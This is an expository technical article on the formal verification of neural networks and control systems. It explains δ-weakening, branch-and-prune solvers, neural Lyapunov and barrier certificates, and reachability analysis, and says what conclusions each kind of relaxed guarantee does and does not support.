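# What a guarantee about a relaxed or perturbed problem says about the real system

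## What changes when a hard problem is relaxed, and which answers survive

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers have long applied it to computer programs, and they now also apply it to computer-controlled machines and neural networks. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, not just the cases somebody tested. For a system with real-valued inputs, that means infinitely many cases.

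A proof needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, which neural networks often lack. Nobody can write down the mathematical condition under which a picture shows a dog, and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) points out that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Verification therefore deals with narrower properties that do have a formula, such as that small changes to an image do not change its classification, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender. A state is usually considered safe if the system cannot reach a bad state from it, which is the definition *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Moggi, Farjudian et al., 2017) gives.

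### The exact question and why it is often out of reach

Suppose a network N accepts inputs from a permitted set, Init, and must never produce an output in another set, Bad. The exact safety question is whether

∃ x ∈ Init such that N(x) ∈ Bad,

that is, whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. The usual robustness check on an image classifier has literally this form, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, observe: Init is a small box around one image and Bad is the region where the decision is wrong.

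In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) express the question of whether a system can be in an unsafe state at step n as a formula over states x₀ to xₙ. The formula requires that x₀ is a permitted starting state, that each later state follows from the one before it by the system's law of motion, and that xₙ is unsafe. If the formula has no solution, the system cannot be in an unsafe state at step n. Checking every step up to n in this way does not show whether the system is safe at step n + 1.

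In both versions "yes" is the bad answer. A solver that returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, is reporting that no violation exists.

Whether a computer can always decide if a formula is true depends on the arithmetic in the formula. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm exists for formulas built from addition and multiplication of real numbers, though it is very slow. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable, which means that no program gives a correct answer in every case, however long it runs. Sine is zero at evenly spaced points, so a formula containing it can single out the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide every question about equations in whole numbers. Sine appears in many practical problems, including the equations of motion of a pendulum or a robot arm.

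Neural networks that use sigmoid or tanh raise a similar difficulty, because these two common choices for the non-linear step in a network contain the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that an algorithm for real arithmetic with exponentials would yield one for exact verification of sigmoid networks. According to Bournez and colleagues, whether such an algorithm exists depends on contested hypotheses.

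Networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, are easier in principle. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so for any given input, each unit is either on or off. For any one on/off pattern, the whole network is a linear function. The question is therefore decidable, because a computer can go through the patterns and solve a linear program for each, using fast algorithms. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

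No cleverer method is known that avoids this growth in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that the question is NP-complete, repairing flaws in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. (NP-complete problems are those for which a fast general algorithm would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have resisted one.) Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, groups of units compute "and", "or" and "not", and the output reaches its target only if every clause of the puzzle holds. Since inputs are real numbers, the construction also has to exclude values between 0 and 1, and for this Sälzer and Lange add a small component that computes

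z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1. The corresponding component in the earlier proof let other values through.

The problem stays hard under several restrictions. Sälzer and Lange show that it is already hard for networks with a single layer and a single output. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that, for specifications made of linear constraints, it remains NP-complete when the network runs in fixed-precision arithmetic. When a system applies the same ReLU network repeatedly, as a controller does, with no time limit, Bournez and colleagues prove the question undecidable even for networks four units wide. The complementary question, whether the network is safe for every permitted input, is co-NP-complete, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks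 as Decision Problems*, places several related security questions at that level too. These are all worst-case results, so a particular network may be easy to verify, and Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is tractable when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound. Someone who must certify a large network cannot count on either.

### A scale that over-reads

We usually deal with a hard problem by solving an easier one and reasoning back to the original. For example, suppose a goods hoist has a limit of 100 kg, and the only scale available reads up to 5 kg too high but never too low. A crate that reads 97 kg weighs between 92 and 97 kg, so the hoist can take it despite the scale's error. If another crate reads 103 kg, we can't tell from the reading alone whether it is within the limit, because it could weigh anything from 98 to 103 kg.

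A *relaxation* is a version of a problem that allows everything the original allows, and more. In the hoist example, "does the crate weigh over 100 kg?" is relaxed to "does the scale show over 100 kg?", and the answer to the new question is yes for every overweight crate and for a few that are within the limit. An *overapproximation* is a computed set that contains the true set and usually more. For a moving system, the true set is normally the *reachable set*, meaning all states the system can get into from its permitted starting states.

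The 98 kg crate that reads 103 is a *spurious counterexample*, a violation in the relaxed problem that does not occur in the original. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses the term for the erroneous violations that simplified models of programs admit. The *margin* is the distance between what the proof establishes and the point where the safety property would fail. A reading of 97 proves that the crate weighs at most 97 kg, so the margin is 3 kg, even if the hoist actually has 8 kg to spare.

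A method is *sound* if every "proved" answer it gives is true of the object it analysed. Clearing crates by their reading is sound, but so is refusing every crate, so a sound method can still be useless. A method is *complete* if it proves every true property, given enough time. The scale is not complete, because it never clears the 98 kg crate. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "NP-complete". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows a verifier to output true, false or unknown, and a reading of 103 should give "unknown". Many tools print "not verified" instead. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains that this answer from an incomplete method can mean either that the network lacks the property or that the method was too loose to prove it.

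Papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. Moggi and colleagues call a wrong "unsafe" verdict a false negative, while *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, an introduction to a widely used way of overapproximating programs, calls it a false positive. "False alarm" avoids the confusion. The same introduction says false alarms are inevitable because the underlying questions are undecidable. That is true for programs in general, but for a single pass through a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, a complete method can in principle eliminate every false alarm, and the obstacle is running time.

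A scale reading above 105 kg would prove the opposite, because the scale's error has a known maximum. Fast verification methods for neural networks generally have no such maximum. Li and colleagues cite a theorem about how far from an input a method can certify the network's answer. Unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm, no fast method can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the distance that a complete method would. A bad result from a fast method may therefore be far from the truth, with nothing in the output to show it.

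### Three kinds of changed problem

People use "relaxed", "perturbed" and "approximate" loosely for at least three different changes to a problem. An analyst may enlarge the problem to include behaviour the system does not have, ask about a whole neighbourhood of the real input, or prove something about a different object that stands in for the real one. The table shows what we can conclude from each answer.

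| Change to the problem | Examples | A positive answer ("safe", "certified") permits one to say | A negative answer permits one to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged problem | δ-weakening; enclosing set | The original problem has no violation. | The enlarged problem has a violation, or the method could not exclude one. The original may still be safe. |
| Neighbourhood of the real input | Certified radius | The classifier gives the same answer at the real input and everywhere within the radius. | With a complete method: some input within the radius gets a different answer. With an incomplete method: nothing definite. |
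| Replaced object | Smoothed classifier; exact-arithmetic model; simplified dynamics | The replacement is safe. Nothing follows for the original without a proof that the two are close enough. | The replacement has a violation. Nothing follows for the original until someone reproduces the violation there. |

**Enlarged problems.** The *δ-weakening* of a formula loosens each condition f = 0 to |f| ≤ δ, where the user chooses a small positive δ. Any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, so if the weakened formula has no solution, neither does the original. For example, no real number satisfies x² + 0.001 = 0. With δ = 0.01 the condition becomes |x² + 0.001| ≤ 0.01, which has x = 0 as a spurious solution. With δ = 0.0001 there is no solution. δ-complete solvers return either "unsat", meaning that the original has no solution, or "δ-sat", meaning that the δ-weakening has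 one. Both are true of the example with δ = 0.01, and the definition of Gao and colleagues lets the solver return either.

An enclosing set works by the same logic. The analyst computes an overapproximation of the reachable set and checks whether it touches the unsafe set. If it does not, the true reachable set cannot touch the unsafe set either. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which applies this test to models of power systems over a limited period, calls the certificate "sound and one-sided".

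This reasoning works only if the computed set contains everything the system can do, and that condition is easy to violate. Moggi and colleagues show that the textbook definition of reachability can fail to meet it for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. Their example is a ball that loses speed at each bounce and receives a kick once it comes to rest. The ball comes to rest in finite time but after infinitely many bounces, so a definition that counts only finitely many steps leaves out the kick and all the motion after it. A "safe" answer based on that smaller set could be false.

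The other condition is that the question must be whether something bad *can* happen. An enlarged set cannot prove that a system can reach a state it ought to reach. If the set for an aircraft includes the runway, for example, the aircraft may get there only through behaviours that the relaxation added.

**Neighbourhoods.** A *certified radius* is a distance from an input within which a proof shows that a classifier's answer does not change. For the hoist, this is like proving that it can lift any load within 5 kg of a crate known to weigh 90 kg. The guarantee covers the real input, which is at the centre of the region, and the rest of the region is margin against noise or tampering. Running the network already gives the answer at the centre, so the proof adds only the margin.

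Li and colleagues turn the check into a minimisation. For each incorrect class, they minimise the correct class's score minus that class's score over the ball of inputs around x₀. If the minimum is positive for every incorrect class, no input in the ball changes the answer. They measure against the correct label, whereas Szász and colleagues measure against whatever label the network gives x₀. Under the second definition, a network can be certified even when its answer is wrong, so readers need to know which definition a certificate uses.

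A neighbourhood also enlarges the problem, from one input to many, but the extra cases are ones somebody wants to check. A violation near the real input is a fact about the network, while a violation in an enclosing set may not correspond to any behaviour of the system. Perturbing a formula by δ can produce either kind of enlargement. Gao and colleagues argue that a system which a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice, so "δ-sat" is useful to know even when the original formula has no solution. The argument is persuasive if δ stands for a disturbance that could occur, such as a sensor error or a part slightly out of tolerance. As they acknowledge, it does not help in pure mathematics, because a statement that is nearly false is still true.

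**Replaced objects.** Here the proof is about a substitute for the real system, built to the same specification. The result may be a good guide to the real system, but someone has to show that the two cannot differ by more than the margin by which the guarantee holds.

Replacement is common and easily overlooked. A *smoothed classifier* returns the majority answer that an existing classifier, the *base classifier*, gives over noisy copies of the input. A certificate for the smoothed classifier does not extend to the base classifier. Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues conclude that the deployed network is a different mathematical object from the one in the proof. Proofs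 about physical systems have the same gap because their equations leave out part of what happens in the machine.

One remedy is to deploy the replacement itself. A company that runs the smoothed classifier in its product can use that classifier's certificate directly. The other is to show that the replacement stays close to the original. If their outputs never differ by more than some amount η, and the proof for the replacement leaves a margin greater than η, the original is safe as well. In effect, this turns the replacement back into an enlarged problem, with η as the enlargement.

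A single guarantee often involves all three changes. A typical certificate for an image classifier covers a ball of inputs (a neighbourhood). The tool that produces it encloses the network's possible outputs in a larger set (an enlargement) and treats the weights and sums as exact real numbers (a replacement). If the property holds for the whole enclosing set, it holds for the exact network on every image in the ball. The guarantee doesn't extend to the program that actually runs until someone bounds its rounding error.

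## Checking a formula up to a numerical tolerance

The δ-weakening loosens each condition f = 0 to |f| ≤ δ, which can make an undecidable question decidable. Gao and colleagues prove this for formulas in which each variable ranges over a bounded interval, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, and a computer can approximate each function as closely as the user likes. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and the solutions of many differential equations qualify, but functions with sudden jumps do not.

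Inequalities fit the same scheme. Gao and colleagues rewrite g ≥ 0 as g − v = 0, where v is a new nonnegative variable. Loosening this equation by δ amounts to replacing g ≥ 0 with g ≥ −δ.

### Why a tolerance makes the question decidable

A computer that works to finitely many digits cannot always tell zero from a very small number. With a tolerance it does not have to. For a single condition f = 0, the proof by Gao and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

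1. Choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any permitted point and the nearest grid point.
2. Calculate f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If some result is smaller than δ/2 in size, the true value there is below 5δ/8. The δ-weakening has a solution, and the answer is δ-sat.
4. If every result is at least δ/2 in size, the true values at the grid points are at least 3δ/8, and those everywhere else are at least δ/8. So f is never zero, and the answer is unsat.

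One of the last two cases always occurs, so the procedure always finishes. When unsat and δ-sat are both true, either answer is correct under the definition, and the proof depends on this. A solver that had to return δ-sat exactly when the δ-weakening is true would have to distinguish |f| = δ from |f| slightly above δ, which is the original difficulty again.

The problem is decidable, but solving it can be slow because the number of grid points multiplies with every extra variable. Gao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete for formulas built from addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines, provided there is a limit on how deeply the functions nest. The reachability question for ReLU networks is also NP-complete. For formulas that include differential equations, the problem can be PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder.

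### Branch-and-prune

Practical solvers avoid the grid. dReal, the open-source solver behind most of the work in this section, uses branch-and-prune, which handles whole boxes of values at once. It relies on interval arithmetic, which takes a range for each variable and computes a range guaranteed to contain every value of f.

Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with the equation x − y² = 0, where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is 2 or more, y² is at least 4, and x − y² is at most −2. That part of the box contains no solution, so the solver cuts the range of y down to [0, 2]. When pruning makes no more progress, the solver branches, splitting the box in two and treating each half separately. The answer is unsat if every box ends up empty, and δ-sat if a sufficiently small box survives. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama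 and Gao, 2018) describes a version in which a box is small enough when the calculated range of f over it is no wider than δ. Since that range still contains zero, every point in the box satisfies |f| ≤ δ.

A solver has to decide whether x² − x + 0.26 = 0 has a solution on [0, 1], with δ = 0.001. There is none, because the left side, f(x), equals (x − 0.5)² + 0.01. But interval arithmetic treats x² and x as if they varied independently, so it gives f a range from −0.74 to 1.26, which contains zero. The solver therefore has to split the interval into smaller boxes. On a box from a to a + w, the lower end of the calculated range is f(a) − w. Since f(a) is at least 0.01, the solver can discard every box narrower than 0.01. Seven rounds of halving are enough, and they produce at most 128 boxes. A problem that needed boxes this narrow in each of ten variables could produce about 10²¹.

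Formulas that contain "or" also need a solver for propositional logic, which picks a combination of conditions that would make the formula true. Branch-and-prune then checks that combination. The answer is unsat only if every combination fails.

Gao and colleagues place three conditions on the pruning step:

- Pruning must never enlarge a box. Otherwise it could keep restoring the original box, and the algorithm would never stop.
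- It must leave only boxes on which the calculated range of f contains zero. Otherwise it could cut the box [−1, 1] for x² + 1 = 0 down to the single point 1, and the solver would return δ-sat although x² + 1 equals 2 there.
- It must never remove a true solution. Otherwise it could empty every box, and the solver would return unsat for every formula.

For safety proofs, removing a true solution is the dangerous mistake because it can produce a false "unsat", while keeping a box that should have been removed only causes a false alarm. The condition meant to rule out these false alarms is too weak as worded. An interval rule that always returned the range [−1000, 1000] would satisfy it, and the solver would still report x² + 1 = 0 as δ-sat. The calculated ranges have to tighten as the boxes shrink. Kong and colleagues ensure this by requiring every point of a small surviving box to satisfy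 the formula up to an error proportional to the box's width.

### What the size of δ means

The equation e^(−x) = 0 has no solution on [0, 10], because e^(−x) is always positive, though it falls to about 0.000045 at x = 10. With δ = 0.001, the weakened condition e^(−x) ≤ 0.001 holds from x ≈ 6.91 onwards, so a solver may return either δ-sat or unsat. With δ = 0.00001, the weakened condition holds nowhere on the interval, so the solver must return unsat.

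Multiplying the equation by 1,000 gives 1,000e^(−x) = 0, which still has no solutions. But with δ = 0.001, the weakened condition now requires e^(−x) ≤ 0.000001, which holds only when x is at least about 13.8, so the solver must return unsat. The effect of δ therefore depends on how the formula is written, and a value of δ means little without the formula.

Branch-and-prune returns unsat for e^(−x) = 0 whatever the value of δ. The calculated range over the whole box runs from about 0.000045 to 1, which excludes 0, so the algorithm discards the box at the first step. An unsat result obtained with δ = 0.001 applies only to the original formula and does not show that the result would survive a disturbance of 0.001. Proving robustness requires putting the disturbance into the formula, for example as e^(−x) = d with |d| ≤ 0.001. That formula has solutions, so the solver can no longer return unsat.

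A δ-sat answer comes with a point or a small box, which may lie far from any true solution even when one exists. For example, the only solution of x⁴ = 0 is x = 0, but with δ = 0.0001 the weakened condition holds for every x between −0.1 and 0.1. The reported point can therefore be off by 0.1, which is a thousand times δ.

An *error bound* is an inequality that converts an error in f into a distance from the true solutions. If S is the set of true solutions, it usually has the form

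distance(x, S) ≤ c · |f(x)|^γ,

with positive constants c and γ. For f(x) = x both constants are 1. For f(x) = x⁴, γ is ¼, so bringing the reported point ten times closer takes a δ ten thousand times smaller. A theorem by Stanisław Łojasiewicz guarantees that such constants exist for polynomials, exponentials and sines on a bounded closed region, but it does not supply their values, and δ-sat does not reveal them either. Moreover, an error bound presupposes that there is a true solution. For e^(−x) = 0 there is nothing to be close to.

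If a δ-change would make a system unsafe, the argument goes, the system can hardly count as safe. The strength of this argument depends on how large a physical change δ represents. Suppose a formula describes a vehicle's position in metres at each time step, and δ is 0.01. The weakened formula lets the position differ from what the law of motion predicts by up to a centimetre at every step, in whichever direction is worst. Wind or an uneven road could cause that, so a δ-sat answer is a fair warning. If the same formula is in kilometres, δ = 0.01 lets the position differ by up to ten metres at every step.

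Some conditions describe nothing that a disturbance could change. A model of a robot arm may contain variables s and c for the sine and cosine of a joint angle, together with the condition s² + c² = 1. Weakening this condition allows values of s and c that are not the sine and cosine of any angle. No bump or sensor error could cause a collision that occurs only for such values. It is best to remove definitions like this one by substitution where possible. Since the same δ applies to conditions in metres, radians and seconds, it also makes sense to divide each condition by its own realistic tolerance and set δ to 1.

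### When the wanted answer is "a solution exists"

In design problems, unlike those discussed so far, "unsat" is usually the bad answer. An engineer looking for a controller wants to know whether there are settings p such that f(p, x) ≥ 0 for all states x. Logicians call this an exists-forall problem. Minimizing a function has the same structure, since it means finding an x that no other point improves on.

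Kong and colleagues extend δ-complete solving to problems where an engineer wants settings p that keep f(p, x) ≥ 0 for all x. The engineer hopes for the answer δ-sat, but this means only that some settings achieve the relaxed condition f(p, x) ≥ −δ for all x. If f is the distance in metres between a robot and a wall, and δ is 0.05, the robot may end up five centimetres inside the wall.

The remedy is to tighten the specification by more than δ before solving. If the engineer requires f ≥ 0.06, a δ-sat answer with δ = 0.05 guarantees f ≥ 0.01. However, the solver may return unsat for the tightened problem even though an acceptable controller exists.

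The same difficulty occurs inside the algorithm. To rule out bad settings, it searches for states that violate the requirement, and that search has a tolerance too. A spurious violation rules nothing out, and the solver could then report δ-sat with settings that do not satisfy even the weakened requirement. Kong and colleagues therefore search for violations of at least ε, using a smaller tolerance δ′, with

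0 < δ′ < ε < δ.

Any state found this way has f ≤ −ε + δ′, which is below zero, so the violation is real. If the search finds nothing, f is above −ε everywhere and hence above −δ, as the definition of δ-sat requires. The experiments used ε = 0.99δ and δ′ = 0.98δ.

The method can find Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles at a desired resting point. A Lyapunov function V acts like energy. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion of the system. For a pendulum, with δ = 0.05, the query required the expression for V to exceed 0.5 and the expression for its rate of change to be below −0.5. Weakening each condition by δ still leaves a margin of 0.45. The solver found a function in 44 seconds.

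Even here, the result covers fewer states than the query does. The query applied to states whose squared distance r² from the resting point is between 0.01 and 1, but the weakening loosens those limits too. Strictly, the δ-sat answer covers only r² between 0.06 and 0.95, so the radius of the uncovered region around the resting point grows from 0.1 to about 0.24.

The query for a second system, in effect a damped spring whose stiffness changes with time, contained no margin. It required V > 0 and a negative rate of change of V, again with δ = 0.05, so a function that is zero everywhere would meet the weakened versions of both conditions. The function that Kong and colleagues report meets the exact conditions over the times they specified, from t = 0.1 to t = 1, but showing this takes a separate calculation. The same calculation shows that the function fails the conditions later in the cycle,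 when sin t exceeds about 0.96.

### Neural Lyapunov functions and the hole at the origin

The usual way around these problems is to find a candidate by any method and then have the solver search for a violation, so that "unsat" is again the answer to rely on. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) train a controller and a neural network V together. dReal then searches for a state where V is not positive or does not decrease. If it returns one, they add that state to the training data and continue training. Some of these states are spurious, but they do no harm as training examples. When dReal returns "unsat", the conditions hold throughout the region it searched.

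That region excludes a neighborhood of the resting point, which is normally the origin. At the resting point, V and its rate of change are both zero. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains that the calculated ranges in any small box around this point contain zero, so the solver cannot confirm a strict inequality. Chang and colleagues therefore search only where the sum of the squared state variables is at least ε. They choose δ much smaller than ε to get fewer spurious violations, and δ does not affect the validity of an unsat answer.

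They describe the states inside the hole as physically insignificant, but their values of ε do not always support this. Since ε limits the *squared* distance, the hole has radius √ε. They trained with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, which gives a radius of 0.5. For a two-link robot, that is the radius of the whole region in which they report a Lyapunov function, so the result there depends entirely on a second check with ε = 0.01. For the inverted pendulum, the final ε was 0.04, which leaves a hole of radius 0.2, or about 11 degrees of tilt when the pendulum is momentarily still. On two of the four benchmarks, they also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. An unsat answer on those benchmarks proves the relaxed conditions but not the exact ones.

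Inside the hole, the system might oscillate indefinitely or come to rest at the wrong point, but one can still limit how far it strays. Let c be the largest value of V on the surface of the hole. A trajectory that leaves the hole starts with V at most c, and V then falls, so the trajectory stays where V ≤ c, provided that this region lies within the verified one. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) remark in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* that cutting out a small region is common practice, and that researchers study the resulting weaker property as ε-stability. Their tool, Fossil 2.0, cuts out such a region when it uses dReal, but does not need to when it uses Z3, a solver that handles polynomials exactly.

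For a landing vehicle, staying near the target may be all that anyone needs. For a claim that the system converges to the target, someone has to fill the hole, and several recent papers do so with a separate argument:

- *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses a second, quadratic Lyapunov function inside the hole.
- *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses the fact that the lowest-order terms of the equations dominate near the origin. If those terms make V fall by a known margin, and the other terms together are smaller than that margin up to some radius, V falls everywhere within the radius. dReal or α,β-CROWN, a verifier designed for neural networks, then checks the region outside.
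- *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also proves the decrease inside the hole separately. Outside, dReal checks one small cube at a time. If a cube fails, the method drops it along with all grid points at higher values of V, so a false alarm makes the certified region smaller but not wrong.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) takes an easier approach and replaces the excluded box with the set where V is below some small value. V falls along trajectories everywhere on the edge of that set, so a trajectory that enters cannot leave. The proof still does not establish convergence to the target.

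### Barrier certificates and exact checks

A *barrier certificate* proves that a system never enters an unsafe region, however long it runs. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) train a neural network B for which B ≤ 0 at every starting state and B > 0 at every unsafe state. Wherever B = 0, B's rate of change along the system's motion must not be positive. The argument is that a trajectory starting where B ≤ 0 then cannot reach a state where B > 0. dReal or Z3 searches for a state that violates one of these conditions.

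The condition on the rate of change is slightly too weak. Suppose x increases at a constant rate of 1, the starting states lie between −2 and −1, and the unsafe states lie between 1 and 2. The function B = x³ meets all the conditions, because its rate of change, 3x², is zero at x = 0. Yet every trajectory enters the unsafe region, so an "unsat" result for these conditions does not prove safety, even if the solver is reliable. Edwards and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the rate to be strictly negative.

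Edwards and colleagues note that their training loop may never finish, even when the candidate is valid, because dReal can keep returning spurious violations that exist only in the weakened formula. They stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds, usually 25, and count an unfinished run as a failure. On most of their benchmarks at least nine runs in ten succeeded, but on the worst only half did.

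Newer work relies less on tolerances by dividing the state space into regions where a ReLU network is linear. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the regions of a ReLU Lyapunov function V and checks them in parallel. Checking the corners of each region is enough to confirm that V is positive, because a linear function takes its lowest value at a corner. The slope of V is constant within a region, so the only non-linear part of the decrease condition comes from the system's dynamics. In one example, a candidate with eight neurons divides the space into 16 regions, and the method finds violations in ten of them and passes these back for further training. The paper also proves that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so large networks can still be impractical to verify.

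*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for barriers. It gives a condition that holds exactly when no trajectory can leave the set that the network marks as safe. The condition is that the motion at the edge of the set must not point outwards in any linear region that meets the edge. The non-strict version is enough here because a linear piece cannot flatten out at the edge as x³ does.

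If polynomials describe the system's motion, Z3 can decide this condition exactly, and both of its answers are conclusive. For other systems, the method uses dReal, where only unsat is conclusive. To avoid an inconclusive δ-sat answer, the method first runs an ordinary optimiser to look for a point on the edge where the motion points outwards. Such a point is a real violation, with no tolerance involved. On 24 certificates for systems with two to six state variables, the method verified 17 and refuted seven. The quickest case took four seconds, and the slowest, with only 24 neurons, took more than eight and a half hours. A refuted certificate does not mean the system is unsafe, since a different function might still prove it safe.

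## Computing a set that contains everything a system can do

Reachability analysis works forward in time from the permitted starting states to build an overapproximation of the reachable set, which is a set that contains every state the system can reach. Unlike a safety proof by barrier certificate, it doesn't depend on someone finding a suitable function.

Simulation also works forward in time, but each run follows only one starting state, so it can miss rare behaviour. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a small system with four modes of operation, one of which appears in only 6 of 5,000 random runs. They have also seen nearly 100 million random simulations of more realistic systems miss a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. In earlier work on an automated insulin pump, they computed all the blood glucose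 levels that a model patient could have over 24 hours. With one version of the control algorithm, the whole set stayed below 260 mg/dl, which proves that the model patient's glucose stays below that limit. With another version, the analysis could not prove this.

Other ways to find a reachable set include covering it with simulations and solving a partial differential equation. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that the computation needed for both grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For many methods that push whole sets forward, it grows only polynomially.

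### One time step after another

The procedure is simplest for a linear system, where the state x changes at the rate Ax + w. Here A is a fixed matrix and w is a disturbance that can take any value in a known set W. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, describe a typical scheme. The analyst chooses a set shape, such as a box, and a short time step τ. The computer then does the following:

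1. It encloses every state that the system can be in at any moment from 0 to τ. This is the first set, S₀.
2. It pushes the whole set forward by τ, using the matrix e^(Aτ), which turns an undisturbed state into the state τ later.
3. It enlarges the result to allow for disturbances during the step and for the error in approximating their effect.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the time horizon, which is the end of the period that the analyst wants to cover.
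5. It checks whether any of the sets overlaps the unsafe region.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the formula

Sₖ = e^(Aτ) Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ τW ⊕ βB,

where ⊕ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other, B is a ball of radius 1, and β is the error bound. Halving τ makes β about four times smaller but doubles the number of steps, so the total error roughly halves.

Suppose a machine part is x degrees warmer than the room, with x between 10 and 12 at the start. It cools at x degrees per minute, and draughts change that rate by up to 0.1 either way. Each six-second step multiplies x by about 0.905, and draughts shift the result by at most 0.01. So x lies between 9.03 and 12 throughout the first step. Applying the same calculation to that interval gives 8.16 to 10.87 for the second step, and so on. The sets have to cover the moments within each step because a fast vehicle could pass through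 an obstacle between two checks.

Some specifications require the system to reach a goal. If the whole computed set lies inside the goal at some moment, every possible trajectory is in the goal at that moment. A partial overlap between the computed set and the goal proves nothing, as in the runway example.

Nonlinear systems have no matrix that maps each state to the next. One method replaces the equations with linear ones near the current set and adds a bound on the difference. Another approximates the motion by a polynomial and guesses an interval for the error. The computer applies the equations of motion to the polynomial and the interval together, and if the resulting error interval lies within the guess, the guess was valid. Otherwise, the computer widens the guess and tries again. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set-based tools have analysed linear systems with more than a billion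 state variables, but nonlinear ones with only tens.

When a neural network steers the system, the tool first computes, for each control period, a set containing every command the network could output for the current set of states. It then computes where the system could go under any of those commands.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

A *zonotope* is a set of the form

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

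The point c is the zonotope's centre, and the vectors g₁ to gₚ are its generators. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A box is a zonotope whose generators lie along the coordinate axes. A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error, and it can describe curved sets. The table compares the three shapes for a system with n state variables, based on the survey by Althoff and colleagues.

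| Shape | What the computer stores | What it represents exactly | What forces it to overapproximate | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Two limits per variable | Sums and intersections of boxes | Rotation and most other linear motion | About n operations for a sum |
| Zonotope | A centre and p generators, or n(p + 1) numbers | Any linear motion; sums of zonotopes | Curved motion; intersections | About n³ operations for a linear step with n generators |
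| Taylor model | A polynomial and an error interval | Curved sets, as long as a polynomial describes them | Anything that acts on the error interval; intersections | About n⁴ operations to apply a quadratic function |

The computer can apply a linear step to a zonotope exactly by transforming the centre and each generator. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. The list therefore gets longer with every disturbance, and the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Tools usually prevent this by replacing a complicated zonotope with a simpler one that contains it, which brings back some excess. For linear systems with a fixed matrix, Althoff and colleagues describe a way to avoid this excess by tracking the effects of the starting set and the disturbances separately, so that the sets the computer has to transform never become more complicated.

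The tool has to compute intersections for systems that switch modes, such as a heater with a thermostat. It cuts the set at the switching temperature, and the remaining piece is generally no longer a zonotope.

### Dependency

Excess often arises because a calculation treats related quantities as if they varied independently, as interval arithmetic did with x² and x in the branch-and-prune example. Interval arithmetic even gives x − x, which is always 0, the range [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1].

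The same thing can happen with a controller. Suppose the controller's command is u = −x and the next state is x + u, which is always 0. If x is in [0, 1], then u is in [−1, 0], and a tool that passes on only these ranges computes that the next state is in [−1, 1]. Chen and Sankaranarayanan identify this lost link between state and command as a weakness of tools that simply connect a network analyser to an existing reachability tool. The overestimate grows when the starting set is large or the system is nonlinear. Methods that track how the state depends on the starting state are often more accurate, but also slower.

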